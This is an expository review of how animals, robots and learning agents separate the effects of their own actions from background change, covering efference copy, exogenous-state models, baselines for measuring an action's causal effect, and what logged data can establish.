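# Learning from Observation Which Changes in the World an Agent Controls

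## The problem of telling one's own effects from everything else

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a program playing a video game. What it senses changes partly because of its own actions and partly for other reasons, and both kinds of change reach it through the same senses. Researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning study how an agent can learn to tell the two apart. An agent that can do this knows what it can cause and can notice when something else has intervened.

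The physiologist Erich von Holst illustrated the problem with the branch of a tree. A person who shakes the branch feels the movement through the same receptors in skin and joints as a person who rests a hand on it while the wind shakes it. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) recounts that von Holst called sensation caused by the agent's own action reafference, and sensation with an outside cause exafference. Likewise, a change in what the agent observes contains a controlled effect, which is the part due to its action, and a background change, which would have happened whatever it did. "Due to its action" always means by comparison with some alternative, or baseline, such as doing nothing, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal. Almost every creature that moves faces this problem. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous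 system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) points out that almost any movement of the whole body alters what the senses pick up.

### Efference copy, forward model and comparator

Researchers who study reflexes start from a stimulus and ask what movement follows. *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control* (Hoffmann, 2018) describes how von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt reversed this approach in 1950 by asking what the nervous system does with the reafference, the sensation that a movement produces. They proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each outgoing motor command, the efference copy, and that this copy cancels the reafference, so any sensation that remains must have come from outside.

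A literal copy of a motor command could not cancel the sensation that the movement causes. A command to move the eyes specifies contractions in at least three pairs of muscles, while the result is a shift of signals spread across the retina, and one cannot subtract muscle contractions from an image. Hoffmann concludes that the "copy" must contain an anticipation of the sensation. Later theory therefore puts a forward model between the command and the cancellation. This model uses the command and the current situation to predict what the senses will register next. A comparator then subtracts the prediction from the actual sensation, and the remainder is attributed to the world.

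The best-known evidence comes from a fly. Inside a rotating cylinder with vertical stripes, a fly turns with the stripes, a reflex that keeps it on course when a gust knocks it sideways. When the fly turns voluntarily in a stationary cylinder, the stripes move across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex does not pull it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt showed that the brain does not simply switch off the reflex during voluntary movement. They rotated the fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction of the visual motion. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, report that once the fly began to move in either direction, it kept circling.

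If a rightward sweep of the image counts as +1, a normal fly that turns left receives +1 and predicts +1, so the remainder is zero and the reflex is not triggered. A fly with its head inverted receives −1 but still predicts +1. The remainder is −2, as if the world were rushing to the left, and the reflex turns the fly further left, which increases the mismatch. If the fly merely switched the reflex off during its own turns, inverting the head would have made no difference. Also in 1950, Roger Sperry found similar circling in a swellfish after rotating one of its eyes and covering the other. He called the internal signal "corollary discharge", which is now the broader term. Fukutomi and Carlson use it for any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, and keep "efference copy" for a signal that subtracts.

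In people, the same mechanism would explain some odd errors. Hoffmann cites an experiment in which the physician Kornmüller paralysed his participants' eye muscles and told them to look right, and they saw the whole scene jump to the right. Their eyes had not moved, so the image on the retina stayed still, as it would if the scene had moved along with their gaze. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, describe a study in which people moved one robot arm with the left hand while a second robot stroked the right. The touch tickled more when the experimenters lengthened the delay between movement and stroke or distorted the path more.

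The circuitry is less settled than the behaviour. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, recorded motor-related inputs in the fly's motion-sensitive visual neurons. Earlier work by the same group had found that such inputs silenced one of these neurons during rapid turns in flight. But *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* (2022) describes the neuronal basis of the efference copy as still largely elusive.

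### A grid, a box and a spider

A small artificial world illustrates the vocabulary of machine learning. It is a five-by-five grid, viewed from above, with an agent in one cell and a box in another. A sheet of glass covers the grid, and a spider on the glass moves to a random neighbouring cell at every time step. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it moves into the box, the box slides one cell in the same direction unless a wall stops it.

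The agent's observation, x, is a picture of the whole scene. The state, z, is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, which here are the positions of the agent, box and spider. At each tick the agent chooses an action, a, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose. "Stay" can serve as the null action, which means doing nothing.

A forward model takes the current picture and an action and predicts the next picture. Given "right", it should draw the agent one cell further on and the box too, if the box was in the way. For the spider it can do no better than a faint smear over the neighbouring cells. Such models on a larger scale often go by the name of world models, which Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define by two components: hidden states of the environment, and a model of how those states change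 depending on the action. An inverse model runs the other way. It receives two successive pictures and infers the action between them, so if the agent has moved one cell to the right, the action was "right". If the agent stands against the right-hand wall and nothing but the spider has moved, the action may have been "right" or "stay", and the pictures cannot settle which. (In motor control the second input is the outcome the agent wants, and the inverse model computes the command that should produce it.)

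A picture holds thousands of pixel values, most of them redundant. A latent representation is a compact code that a model computes from the picture. In this world six numbers would be enough, two coordinates each for the agent, the box and the spider. An agent that represents only what it can affect would need just four.

### Why good prediction is not enough

Von Holst's scheme assumes a forward model that predicts only the agent's own effects. Wilkins and Stathis point out that it is unclear how an agent could learn such a model, since it only ever experiences its own effects mixed with other changes.

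In the simplest case the two parts add up:

x′ − x = c(x, a) + b(x) + noise

Here x′ is the next observation, c is the controlled effect and b is the background change. Given enough data, a forward model that minimises its average squared error will converge on the mean change for each observation and action, which is c + b. Neither training the model nor inspecting it afterwards separates c from b, because any function g(x) can be added to c and subtracted from b without changing the predictions. Fixing g requires stipulating what counts as no effect, for instance by requiring that c be zero whenever the agent stays put.

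A comparator with this kind of forward model sorts changes by how predictable they are. Suppose the spider, instead of wandering, crept round the edge of the glass at one cell per tick. The forward model would predict its movement perfectly, the remainder would be zero, and the comparator would treat the movement exactly as it treats the agent's own. The comparator can also make the opposite error. If the box slipped and stayed behind on one push in ten, each push would leave a remainder, even though the agent caused every move the box made. People make this second kind of error when they press gently on one eye and see the world move, an observation that Wilkins and Stathis credit to Hermann von Helmholtz. They cause the shift with their own finger, but the visual system does not discount it as it would for an ordinary eye movement.

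In *Using efference copy and a forward internal model for adaptive biped walking*, Schröder-Schetelig, Manoonpong and Wörgötter (2010) tried to separate the effects of a robot's own walking from those of the ground beneath it. Their robot, RunBot, has two legs and walks in a circle on the end of a boom. They trained a small neural network on ten walks over level floor to predict the next accelerometer reading from copies of eight motor signals and the readings of four joint angles. On a slope, they treated the difference between actual and predicted acceleration as the external part, and used it to lean the robot's upper body forward when it slowed and back when it sped up. On a track that steepened to 3.7 degrees, RunBot fell in all 20 runs without this correction and reached the end in 90 per cent of runs with the best setting. On a track that steepened to 4.7 degrees, most settings succeeded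 in fewer than half the runs.

Wilkins and Stathis object that the network learned to predict gravity's effect on the accelerometer together with everything else, even though the robot's motors did not cause it. They argue that the robot would therefore fail to stabilise itself on Mars. This was a reasonable engineering choice, since gravity is constant on Earth and RunBot's designers only wanted a model of normal walking, against which a slope would stand out. The objection still holds, however, because what counted as self-caused depended on the floor that the designers chose for training. If they had trained the network on a ramp, the ramp's effect on the accelerometer would have counted as self-caused too.

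Two details of the RunBot experiments support this. The designers held the upper body in one position during training. They explain that with data from several positions, the prediction error on level floor would have been close to zero whatever the posture, and random fluctuations would have driven the upper body anywhere, so a network that predicted more would have been less useful. They also compared inputs, and the mean squared error was about 0.0047 with the motor copies alone, 0.0017 with the joint angles alone, and 0.0011 with both. Because the joint angles partly result from earlier commands, the higher error with the motor copies alone does not mean that the commands contributed little. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of a change the current action caused.

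Not every agent needs to tell its own effects from everything else. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, simulated a two-wheeled robot whose light sensors registered an equal mix of real light and interference from its own motors. They designed the interference so that a controller could predict and subtract it, but the controllers that evolved tended to regulate it through the robot's movements, and some came to depend on it. However, these robots only had to approach one stationary light. An agent that reuses what it has learned for a new goal has more need to identify which changes it caused.

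### A match is not a cause

Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019) argue in *A match does not make a sense* that even if a forward model predicted only the controlled effect, an agent could not tell from a match between prediction and outcome that it had caused the outcome. Their subject is the sense of agency, the experience of causing events by acting, which many psychologists explain by the comparator. To have this sense, an agent must represent something like "my action a caused event e", which involves a causal relation and a notion of ownership. A match encodes only that two signals are equal. Matching can therefore sort signals into two groups, but it cannot label the groups "self" and "other".

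They apply this to a robot that had learned to damp the sound of its own motors. The robot may only sort sounds into groups that the researchers interpret as self and other. The researchers may instead have written those labels into the program, but the robot would still have no notion of cause. Or the robot might infer from the match that its own movement produced the sound. Only this last robot could have a sense of agency, which would come from the inference.

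The best reply is that every careful version of the comparator theory treats the match between prediction and outcome as only one cue, which other processes turn into a judgement or a feeling. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues grant this, but answer that experimenters and roboticists have often treated the match as sufficient, and that we can't presume an infant or a machine has the processes a healthy adult has. The reply does seem to rescue the theory as an account of adults, although *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) disputes even that, arguing that what people were trying to achieve matters more than what they predicted. The gap remains for a machine that learns from data, because it has no further processes unless somebody builds them or training produces them.

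Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest testing whether infants infer that they are causing an effect by breaking the connection between the two. In a classic experiment, a ribbon ties an infant's limb to a hanging mobile, and the infant starts to move more. Simulations showed that a simpler mechanism, without any causal model, could produce that increase. The infant's response when the experimenter unties the ribbon is more informative. In a study of infants aged three to four and a half months, the group whose brain responses showed a violated expectation at that point also had a burst of extra movement, as one would expect if they had thought they were moving the mobile.

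### Endogenous and exogenous state

Much of the work in machine learning divides the state of the world, rather than a change in it, into two parts. The endogenous state, s, is everything that the agent's actions can affect, together with anything that influences what those actions do. The exogenous state, ξ (xi), is the rest, and evolves on its own. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an agent that walks beside a pond with a camera. The agent's position on the path is endogenous, while the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are exogenous.

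They give the idea a precise form in the exogenous block Markov decision process, or Ex-BMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of an agent in which the next state depends, possibly with some chance involved, only on the current state and action. In the "block" version the agent sees observations in place of states, and no two states can ever produce the same observation, so that in principle one picture suffices to recover the state behind it. An Ex-BMDP adds that the state splits into z = (s, ξ), that the two parts start out independently, and that they move independently:

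T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

T is the probability of the next state given the variables after the bar, and primes mark the next time step. The action appears only in the first factor, so the agent does not affect ξ. That factor does not include ξ, so the background does not change how an action affects s.

The grid world meets these conditions. Its endogenous state is the positions of the agent and the box, and its exogenous state is the position of the spider. If the agent pushes the box to the right in the middle of the grid, the first factor is 1 for the state in which both have moved one cell to the right. The second factor is ¼ for each of the four cells that a spider away from the edge can reach, and it would still be ¼ if the agent had stayed put. The sheet of glass is needed because a spider on the floor that blocked the box or fled from the agent would belong to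 the endogenous state.

Separating what the agent can affect from everything else leaves far fewer states to learn about. The agent and box can be arranged in 600 ways, and including the spider's 25 possible positions brings the total to 15,000 states. Efroni and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose data requirements grow with the smaller number, regardless of how much else is in the world that the agent doesn't affect.

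Exogenous state differs from background change. RunBot's speed is endogenous because its motors affect it, but gravity also causes part of every change in that speed. The slope under its feet is endogenous too, even though the robot cannot alter it, because the slope affects what a step achieves. So even a perfect split of the state into endogenous and exogenous parts does not determine how much of a change in the endogenous part the agent caused.

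### Three kinds of data

The most informative data for learning what an agent controls are counterfactual pairs, which are two outcomes from the same state, with the same chance events, after different actions. They are easy to produce in a simulator. One can save the grid world, run it forward with "right", restore it, and run it again with "stay" and the same random numbers for the spider. The spider ends up in the same cell both times, so any difference between the two pictures is the controlled effect of "right" relative to "stay". Such pairs are not available outside a simulator, because one can't return to the same state and replay the same chance events with a different action.

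Action-labelled data record what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. RunBot's training walks produced data of this kind. Each record shows only the outcome of the action taken, so the outcomes of other actions must be inferred. How much can be inferred depends partly on the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions during recording. If the agent had stepped right only when the spider was about to do the same, the log would make it look as if the agent controlled the spider.

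Action-free data, such as ordinary video, contain only observations. A learner that watches the grid world this way sees three things move but has no record of which movement anyone chose. It can try to infer a latent action, a code for whatever happened between two frames, but that code could describe the spider's steps as easily as the agent's. Such video is plentiful, and much of current robotics relies on data that people selected in advance. Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with the way animals learn, by acting. They include telling self-generated from external sensations among the biological principles that are not yet central to AI for robots.

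## What it means for an action to have caused a change

Researchers have defined the effect of an action in three main ways, which differ in the alternative they compare the action with. Below, X′(a) is what the agent would observe next if it took action a.

The loosest definition asks whether any other action would have changed the outcome:

a has an effect if X′(a) ≠ X′(a′) for at least one other action a′

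Wilkins and Stathis compare the outcome with that of the null action, which they write ∅. If the agent currently observes x, the effect of a is

δ(a|x) = E[X′(a)|x] − E[X′(∅)|x]

where E[…|x] is the average over all the ways in which chance could turn out after x.

The remaining option is to compare the outcome with what is normal. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2022), in *Did I Do That?*, take the normal outcome to be the average over the available actions:

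effect of a = E[X′(a)|x] − average over all actions a′ of E[X′(a′)|x]

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, make the same kind of comparison in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They note that with more than two actions it is ambiguous which alternative to compare with, and they too choose what would normally have happened. When the outcome of interest is the total future reward, the effect becomes

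A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Researchers already used the difference, Q − V, to train agents. It is called the advantage function, and Pan and colleagues argue that it can be read as a causal effect. V is an average over the possible actions, weighted by how often the agent would choose each one instead of counting them all equally.

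### A box and a bomb

Suppose the agent in the grid world is just to the left of the box, with open floor all around, and stays where it is, so the box does not move. The box would have moved if the agent had gone right, so under the loosest definition staying had an effect on it. The null-action baseline gives zero because it compares staying with itself. Under the average baseline, one action in five moves the box by one cell, so the normal outcome is a movement of 0.2 cells and staying scores −0.2, as if the agent had held the box back a little.

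Unlike the other two definitions, the loosest one tests whether the agent could control the box from where it stands, not whether it did so on this occasion. If two actions lead to different outcomes, the outcome of any third action must differ from at least one of theirs, so every action passes the test, including doing nothing.

In the second case, the agent loses one unit of health to a bomb if it moves left or stays, and none if it moves right. The average change in health is (−1 − 1 + 0)/3 = −2/3. Moving right therefore scores 0 − (−2/3) = +2/3, and the other two actions score −1 − (−2/3) = −1/3 each.

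| Action | Change in health | Would another action have changed it? | Compared with the null action (−1) | Compared with the average (−2/3) | Compared with no loss (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | yes | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Stay | −1 | yes | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | yes | +1 | +2/3 | 0 |

The last column is included because Corcoll and colleagues treat losing no health as normal when they discuss this case in prose. That fits the everyday idea of blame, in which an agent is to blame if it stays and gets hurt, but not if it steps away. But their average does not give zero health loss as the normal outcome.

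Weighting the average by the agent's own policy, as the advantage function does, brings the two readings closer. If the agent moves right with probability p, the normal change in health is −(1 − p), so escaping scores 1 − p and getting hurt scores −p. When p = 1/3 and the other actions are equally likely, these scores match those from the plain average. For an agent that always escapes, p = 1, and losing no health is normal. But the measured effect of an action then depends on the agent's policy. Although the bomb stays the same, the measured effect of escaping shrinks from 2/3 towards zero as the agent learns to escape.

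A weakness of the plain average is that it depends on how the designer divided up the actions. If a second button also made the agent stay, the average would drop to −3/4 and escaping would score +3/4. An earlier paper, *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Corcoll and Vicente, 2020), used the most common outcome instead of the mean. For the box, this gives the intuitive answer, zero. For the bomb, the most common outcome is −1, so escaping scores +1 and getting hurt scores 0, as with the null action.

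### Does doing nothing have effects?

Corcoll and Vicente considered using a special do-nothing action as the baseline but rejected it because, they argued, doing nothing can have effects too. For example, they hold that an agent that does nothing while an enemy moves towards it has a causal effect on its own life. Wilkins and Stathis call this a conceptual oversight. They agree that the agent's observation changes when it does nothing, but attribute the change to the environment. They define the null action as having no causal link to the next observation, which makes it possible to measure how much effect the other actions have.

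The two sides can agree on every fact, including what would happen under each action, and still subtract different baselines. Each baseline is a single number for a given situation, so changing it raises or lowers the scores of all the actions equally. In the bomb case, moving right scores one unit more than staying does in every numerical column of the table. Prediction alone could not determine this shared shift, the function g(x), but choosing a baseline does.

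The dispute doesn't matter for some purposes. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy in proportion to how much better an action turned out than a baseline, and Pan and colleagues note that this baseline may be any function of the state. The choice of baseline changes how noisy the adjustments are, but not their average. The dispute does matter when someone wants to know whether an agent had an effect, because the answer depends on what counts as zero effect.

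Wilkins and Stathis's definition is consistent, but that does not show that idleness is never worth measuring. Under their definition, an agent that could have stepped out of the enemy's way and did not always scores zero. Corcoll and Vicente's proposed baseline, the most common outcome across the agent's possible actions, only sometimes does better. If four of five actions avoid the enemy, the most common outcome is no loss, and staying scores −1. If only one avoids it, the most common outcome is a loss, and staying scores zero. With the mean outcome as the baseline, the score changes more gradually, from −0.8 in the first case to −0.2 in the second. This is arguably a reasonable measure of a missed opportunity, but it is a poor measure of what the agent physically did.

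The null action also has to exist. Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy, or the absence of input in a video game, and they acknowledge that somebody must choose it explicitly. The choice can be hard because a robot arm, for example, can "do nothing" either by letting its motors go slack or by holding its position. If going slack is the null action, the arm's fall is background change and holding it up is a controlled effect. If holding is the null action, the two are reversed.

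Work on teams of agents has run into the same difficulty. When a whole team receives one reward, each member has to work out its own contribution. An older method, difference rewards, replaces one member's action with a default and measures how much the team's reward changes. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) object that the default action can be hard to choose. Their method, tested on units in the strategy game StarCraft, holds the other members' actions fixed and uses as its baseline an average over the actions this member might have taken, weighted by its policy. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that such a baseline measures a member's contribution accurately assuming the member has tried each action often enough in the given state. A continuous range contains infinitely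 many actions to try, so the paper proposes returning to a default action, but one that evolves.

### What counts as normal

The idea of comparing an outcome with what is normal comes from philosophy, where "normal" has several meanings. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) distinguish a statistical sense, meaning the most common or average case, from a prescriptive sense, meaning what ought to happen. They also discuss proposals that take the default to be whatever a system would do if undisturbed, as a body in Newtonian mechanics keeps moving at constant speed in a straight line. On this account, the null action is one version of normality rather than a neutral alternative to it, because the undisturbed course of events is treated as normal.

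Their main example has the same structure as the dispute about doing nothing. A homeowner goes away in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Everyone agrees the flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, but philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour caused their death. Some say omissions are never causes, some that they always are in such cases, some that they are causes of a lesser kind, and some that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

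Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce all four positions by changing only which situations count as more normal than others. If not acting is always more normal than acting, omissions are never causes, which is close to what Wilkins and Stathis stipulate for the null action. One objection to that position is that it isn't always clear what counts as an omission. A film hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath may be doing something or merely not breathing, and it is similarly unclear whether the robot arm is acting when it holds its position.

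An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser shows how strongly the prescriptive sense affects people's judgements. In their story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. Only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. The problem would not have arisen if either had left the pen alone, so comparing each action with doing nothing would give the two equal scores. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, 4.05 against 2.51. It disappeared when professors in the story were also allowed to take pens, with averages of 3.0 for the professor and 3.53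 for the assistant.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that once someone has chosen suitable variables, the causal structure, meaning what would happen under each possible intervention, is objective. Whether we judge that one event caused another also depends on what we consider normal. They add that people can argue rationally about such choices, so a baseline isn't arbitrary merely because somebody had to choose it. But because somebody does have to choose it, readers can compare the controlled effects that two methods report only if both reports state their baseline.

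Blame in the full sense involves more than a baseline. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines how blameworthy an action a is for a bad outcome, relative to one particular alternative a′, as

blame = d · (N − max(C(a′) − C(a), 0)) / N

Here d is how much more likely the outcome was under a than under a′, C is the expected cost of an action, and N sets how much cost reduces blame. In the bomb case, staying rather than moving right raises the probability of injury from 0 to 1, so d = 1. If N is 10 and moving right costs 4 units more than staying, the blame for staying is 0.6. If it costs 10 units more, the blame is 0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) justifies the cost term with the case of someone who could have changed the outcome only by giving up his life. The probabilities can be the ones the agent believed. The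 averaging formula of Corcoll and colleagues includes neither costs nor beliefs, so what they call blame measures causal difference.

### Shared causes and prevented changes

Every definition so far compares outcomes, so an action has no effect under any of them when the outcome would have been the same anyway. Suppose the agent pushes the box to the right just as a second robot does the same. The box moves one cell whether one or both of them push, and no other action by the agent would stop it. The agent's push therefore scores zero under all three definitions.

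Halpern and Hitchcock use a forest fire to illustrate the same problem. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. If a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither event caused the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock start from a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an event can also be a cause if the outcome depends on it in certain imagined circumstances. Had the lightning not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, and vice versa, so both count as causes. Likewise, had the second robot stayed still, the box's movement would have depended on the agent's push, so the push counts as a cause.

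A backup raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, but the first assassin's poison killed him. Halpern and Pearl's definition correctly counts the first assassin's action as the cause because it holds fixed the fact that the second assassin did nothing. Similarly, when a driving program brakes just before an automatic emergency brake would have, its braking stops the car, even though the car would also have stopped if the program had done nothing.

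A score of zero is useful for planning, since the agent could have saved itself the effort, but it would be misleading as a general lesson about pushing or braking. An agent that encountered the box only when the second robot was also pushing would never learn that its own push was strong enough on its own.

However, allowing imagined circumstances can make a definition of causation too broad. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not save him. But if one imagines that the coffee was poisoned, his survival depends on the antidote, so Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause. The equations have the same structure as those for the forest fire, so a definition based only on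 the equations cannot distinguish the two cases.

Normality separates them. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proposed considering only imagined circumstances that are more normal than the actual ones, while Halpern and Hitchcock require them to be at least as normal. Coffee with poison and no antidote is less normal than the actual coffee in one respect and more normal in another. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two situations as incomparable, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The simpler baselines never make this mistake, because they keep the actual situation fixed and vary only the action. For example, if there is no bomb, moving right has no effect on the agent's health.

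If there is a bomb, moving right prevents an injury, and the agent's health stays the same. With the null action as the baseline, the background change is −1 and the controlled effect is +1, which add up to the observed change of zero. A method that checks for the agent's influence only where something visibly changes would miss this effect.

### Average and individual effects

Even with a fixed baseline, an effect can be an average over many occasions or belong to a single one. Wilkins and Stathis illustrate this with an agent that tries to step forward:

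Y′ = A·Z + Y

Y is the agent's position and Y′ is its next position. A is 1 if the agent tries to step forward and 0 if it does nothing, and Z is 1 if the next space is free and 0 if it is blocked. If the space is free 70 per cent of the time, the average effect of trying to step is 0.7 of a space, though each attempt moves the agent either one whole space or not at all.

An agent that can see whether the space is free can do better by conditioning on what it sees. The effect is then 1 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0. Wilkins and Stathis call this the individual effect and focus on it because they consider an average over all observations essentially useless when effects vary this much between observations. For example, in a video game where a chicken crosses a road, the pixels that an action changes depend on where the chicken is.

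Their "individual" effect is still an average over everything that the observation leaves out. If the agent were blindfolded, the effect given what it observed would be 0.7 again. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, warns against mistaking such an average for an individual effect in research on medical and other treatments. In his example, the effect of a treatment on a person is 1 + x + z, where the researcher can measure x but not z. He shows that if x and z are correlated in a particular way, the average effect among people with the same x is exactly 1, whatever x is. Yet with the spread he gives z, the effect is negative for about 36 per cent of people, the opposite of what the average suggests. This can happen even when the estimate of the average is sound.

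An average effect also leaves part of each outcome unexplained. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. Apart from the discounting of later rewards, they divide the total reward G of an episode into three parts:

G = V(s₀) + sum of the agent's advantages + sum of nature's advantages

The first part is the reward the agent could expect at the start. The second, skill, is the effect of its actions on the expected reward. The third, luck, is how much better or worse the resulting states were than the average of those that could have resulted by chance. We can divide the blindfolded agent's attempts in a similar way. Each attempt has an effect of 0.7 relative to doing nothing, and luck adds 0.3 if the space is free or subtracts 0.7 if it is not.

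Another approach is to hold chance fixed, as in a counterfactual pair. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) write the next state as f(x, a, u), where x is the current state, a is the action and u stands for all the chance events in that step. They change a and keep u the same. Their example is a planet whose three suns bring lethal heat and cold at unpredictable times. Someone who took shelter a day too late can ask whether going in a day earlier would have helped, given how the suns actually moved, without predicting what else the suns might have done. The difference between the two outcomes is an individual effect, and for the agent stepping forward it is always 0 or 1.

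An action can have a large individual effect even when its average effect is zero. Pan and Schölkopf describe two people who choose their own lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. Pan and Schölkopf attribute the win to luck, because every choice of numbers had the same expected reward, so the average effect of choosing the winning numbers was zero. But with the same draw, the winner would have got nothing with the other person's numbers, so the individual effect of the choice was a million dollars. The individual effect explains why this person won, but the average effect is the one to use when choosing next week's numbers.

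## What recorded experience can and cannot settle

Outside a simulator, an agent has to learn the effects of its actions from a log of action-labelled data. The obvious way to estimate an effect from such a log is to take all the occasions on which the agent observed x and compare average outcomes:

estimated effect of a = (average X′ after x and a) − (average X′ after x and ∅)

With enough data, this gives δ(a|x), the average effect of a relative to the null action ∅, if two conditions hold. Both actions must sometimes occur in situation x (positivity), and nothing outside x may influence both the choice of action and the outcome (unconfoundedness). An agent that chooses its actions at random satisfies both conditions, but most logs come from agents that had reasons for their actions.

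### A walkway and a crossing

Suppose a robot on a moving walkway always walks forward and advances two metres every second. The belt may be stopped while the robot walks at two metres a second, or the belt and the robot may each contribute one metre. Because the robot has never stood still, even a long log can't be used to determine how much of the movement it caused. If it sometimes runs, one can work out how much further running takes it than walking, but not where it would end up if it stood still. A neural network trained on the log will return a prediction for "stand still", because it returns a number for any input, but no observation constrains that prediction. A baseline that averages over the agent's own policy avoids this problem by giving no weight to actions the agent never takes, but it can't be used to determine how much of the movement came from the belt.

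The second condition fails when a driver brakes whenever a pedestrian appears. Suppose a car passes the same crossing 100 times. On 10 occasions a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes, and on 10 of the other 90 the driver brakes out of habit. A recorder stores the car's speed, whether the driver brakes and, a second later, whether anyone is in the road. Someone is there after 10 of the 20 passes with braking and none of the 80 without. Braking therefore appears to raise the chance of a pedestrian being in the road from 0 to 50 per cent, although it has no effect on that chance.

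A camera that shows the pedestrian before the driver brakes would solve this problem, because one could then compare only occasions that looked alike. On the 90 occasions without a pedestrian, nobody is in the road whether the driver brakes or not, so the estimated effect of braking is correctly zero. But the better a driver responds to danger, the fewer records there are of what happens when the driver doesn't respond. This driver braked on all 10 occasions with a pedestrian, so the log has no record of what happens to a pedestrian when the car keeps going.

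Wilkins and Stathis assume that an agent acts only on its current observation. If so, comparing occasions with the same observation removes every shared cause. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic for animals, whose actions can depend on bodily states they do not sense or on beliefs formed earlier. The problem is worse in logs of human behaviour, because a driver hears sirens and checks mirrors that the recorder does not capture.

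### Policies that ignore the background

Many methods in later sections need a further condition on how the data came about. Efroni and colleagues call a policy endogenous if it depends only on the endogenous state s behind the observation x:

π(a|x) = π(a|s)

A sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance always qualifies, but the actions of a driver who stops at red lights do not. This is because the light determines when the driver brakes, yet it changes regardless of the car and does not affect what the brake does.

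Efroni and colleagues use a two-bit example to show that an agent's policy can correlate the part of the world it controls with the part it cannot affect. The exogenous bit starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The endogenous bit starts at 1, and the agent can either leave it alone or switch it to 0. If the agent switches it exactly when the exogenous bit is 1, the two bits always end up opposite. A model trained to infer the action could then do so from the exogenous bit, and its training would not lead it to ignore that bit. Under an endogenous policy, however, the two parts of the state remain statistically independent at every step. Efroni and colleagues prove that the best guess about the previous endogenous state and action then depends only on the current endogenous state. The guarantees for models that infer the action from its consequences depend on this result.

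This condition is different from unconfoundedness. If the camera shows the traffic light, and the driver occasionally brakes at green and runs a red, one can still estimate what braking does in each situation. But methods that try to discover which parts of the picture to discard run into trouble, because the light carries information about the driver's actions.

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) defends the assumption with the example of a video game player, who is unlikely to turn left because leaves are moving in the background. The assumption is plausible for leaves, but much less so for anything people pay attention to.

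### Two worlds with the same log

Even a perfect log, with every action chosen at random, can leave individual effects undetermined. Suppose an agent has a button and a lamp. Before each trial, a hidden fair coin N lands on 0 or 1. A is 1 if the agent presses the button, and X′ is 1 if the lamp lights. In one world X′ = N, and in another X′ = A XOR N. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

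| Coin N | Lamp without a press, either world | Lamp after a press, X′ = N | Lamp after a press, X′ = A XOR N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | on |
| 1 | on | on | off |

If X′ = N, the button is a dummy, and the lamp lights half the time whatever the agent does. If X′ = A XOR N, the lamp copies the coin when the agent does not press and shows the reverse when it does. The reverse of a fair coin is also a fair coin, so again

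P(X′ = 1 | A = 0) = P(X′ = 1 | A = 1) = ½

Each trial uses a new coin that is independent of the agent's choice, so every possible log is as likely in one world as in the other. No statistical method can tell the two worlds apart, however much data it has. Yet the press never changes the outcome in the dummy world and always changes it in the XOR world, by +1 when N = 0 and by −1 when N = 1. These effects average to zero.

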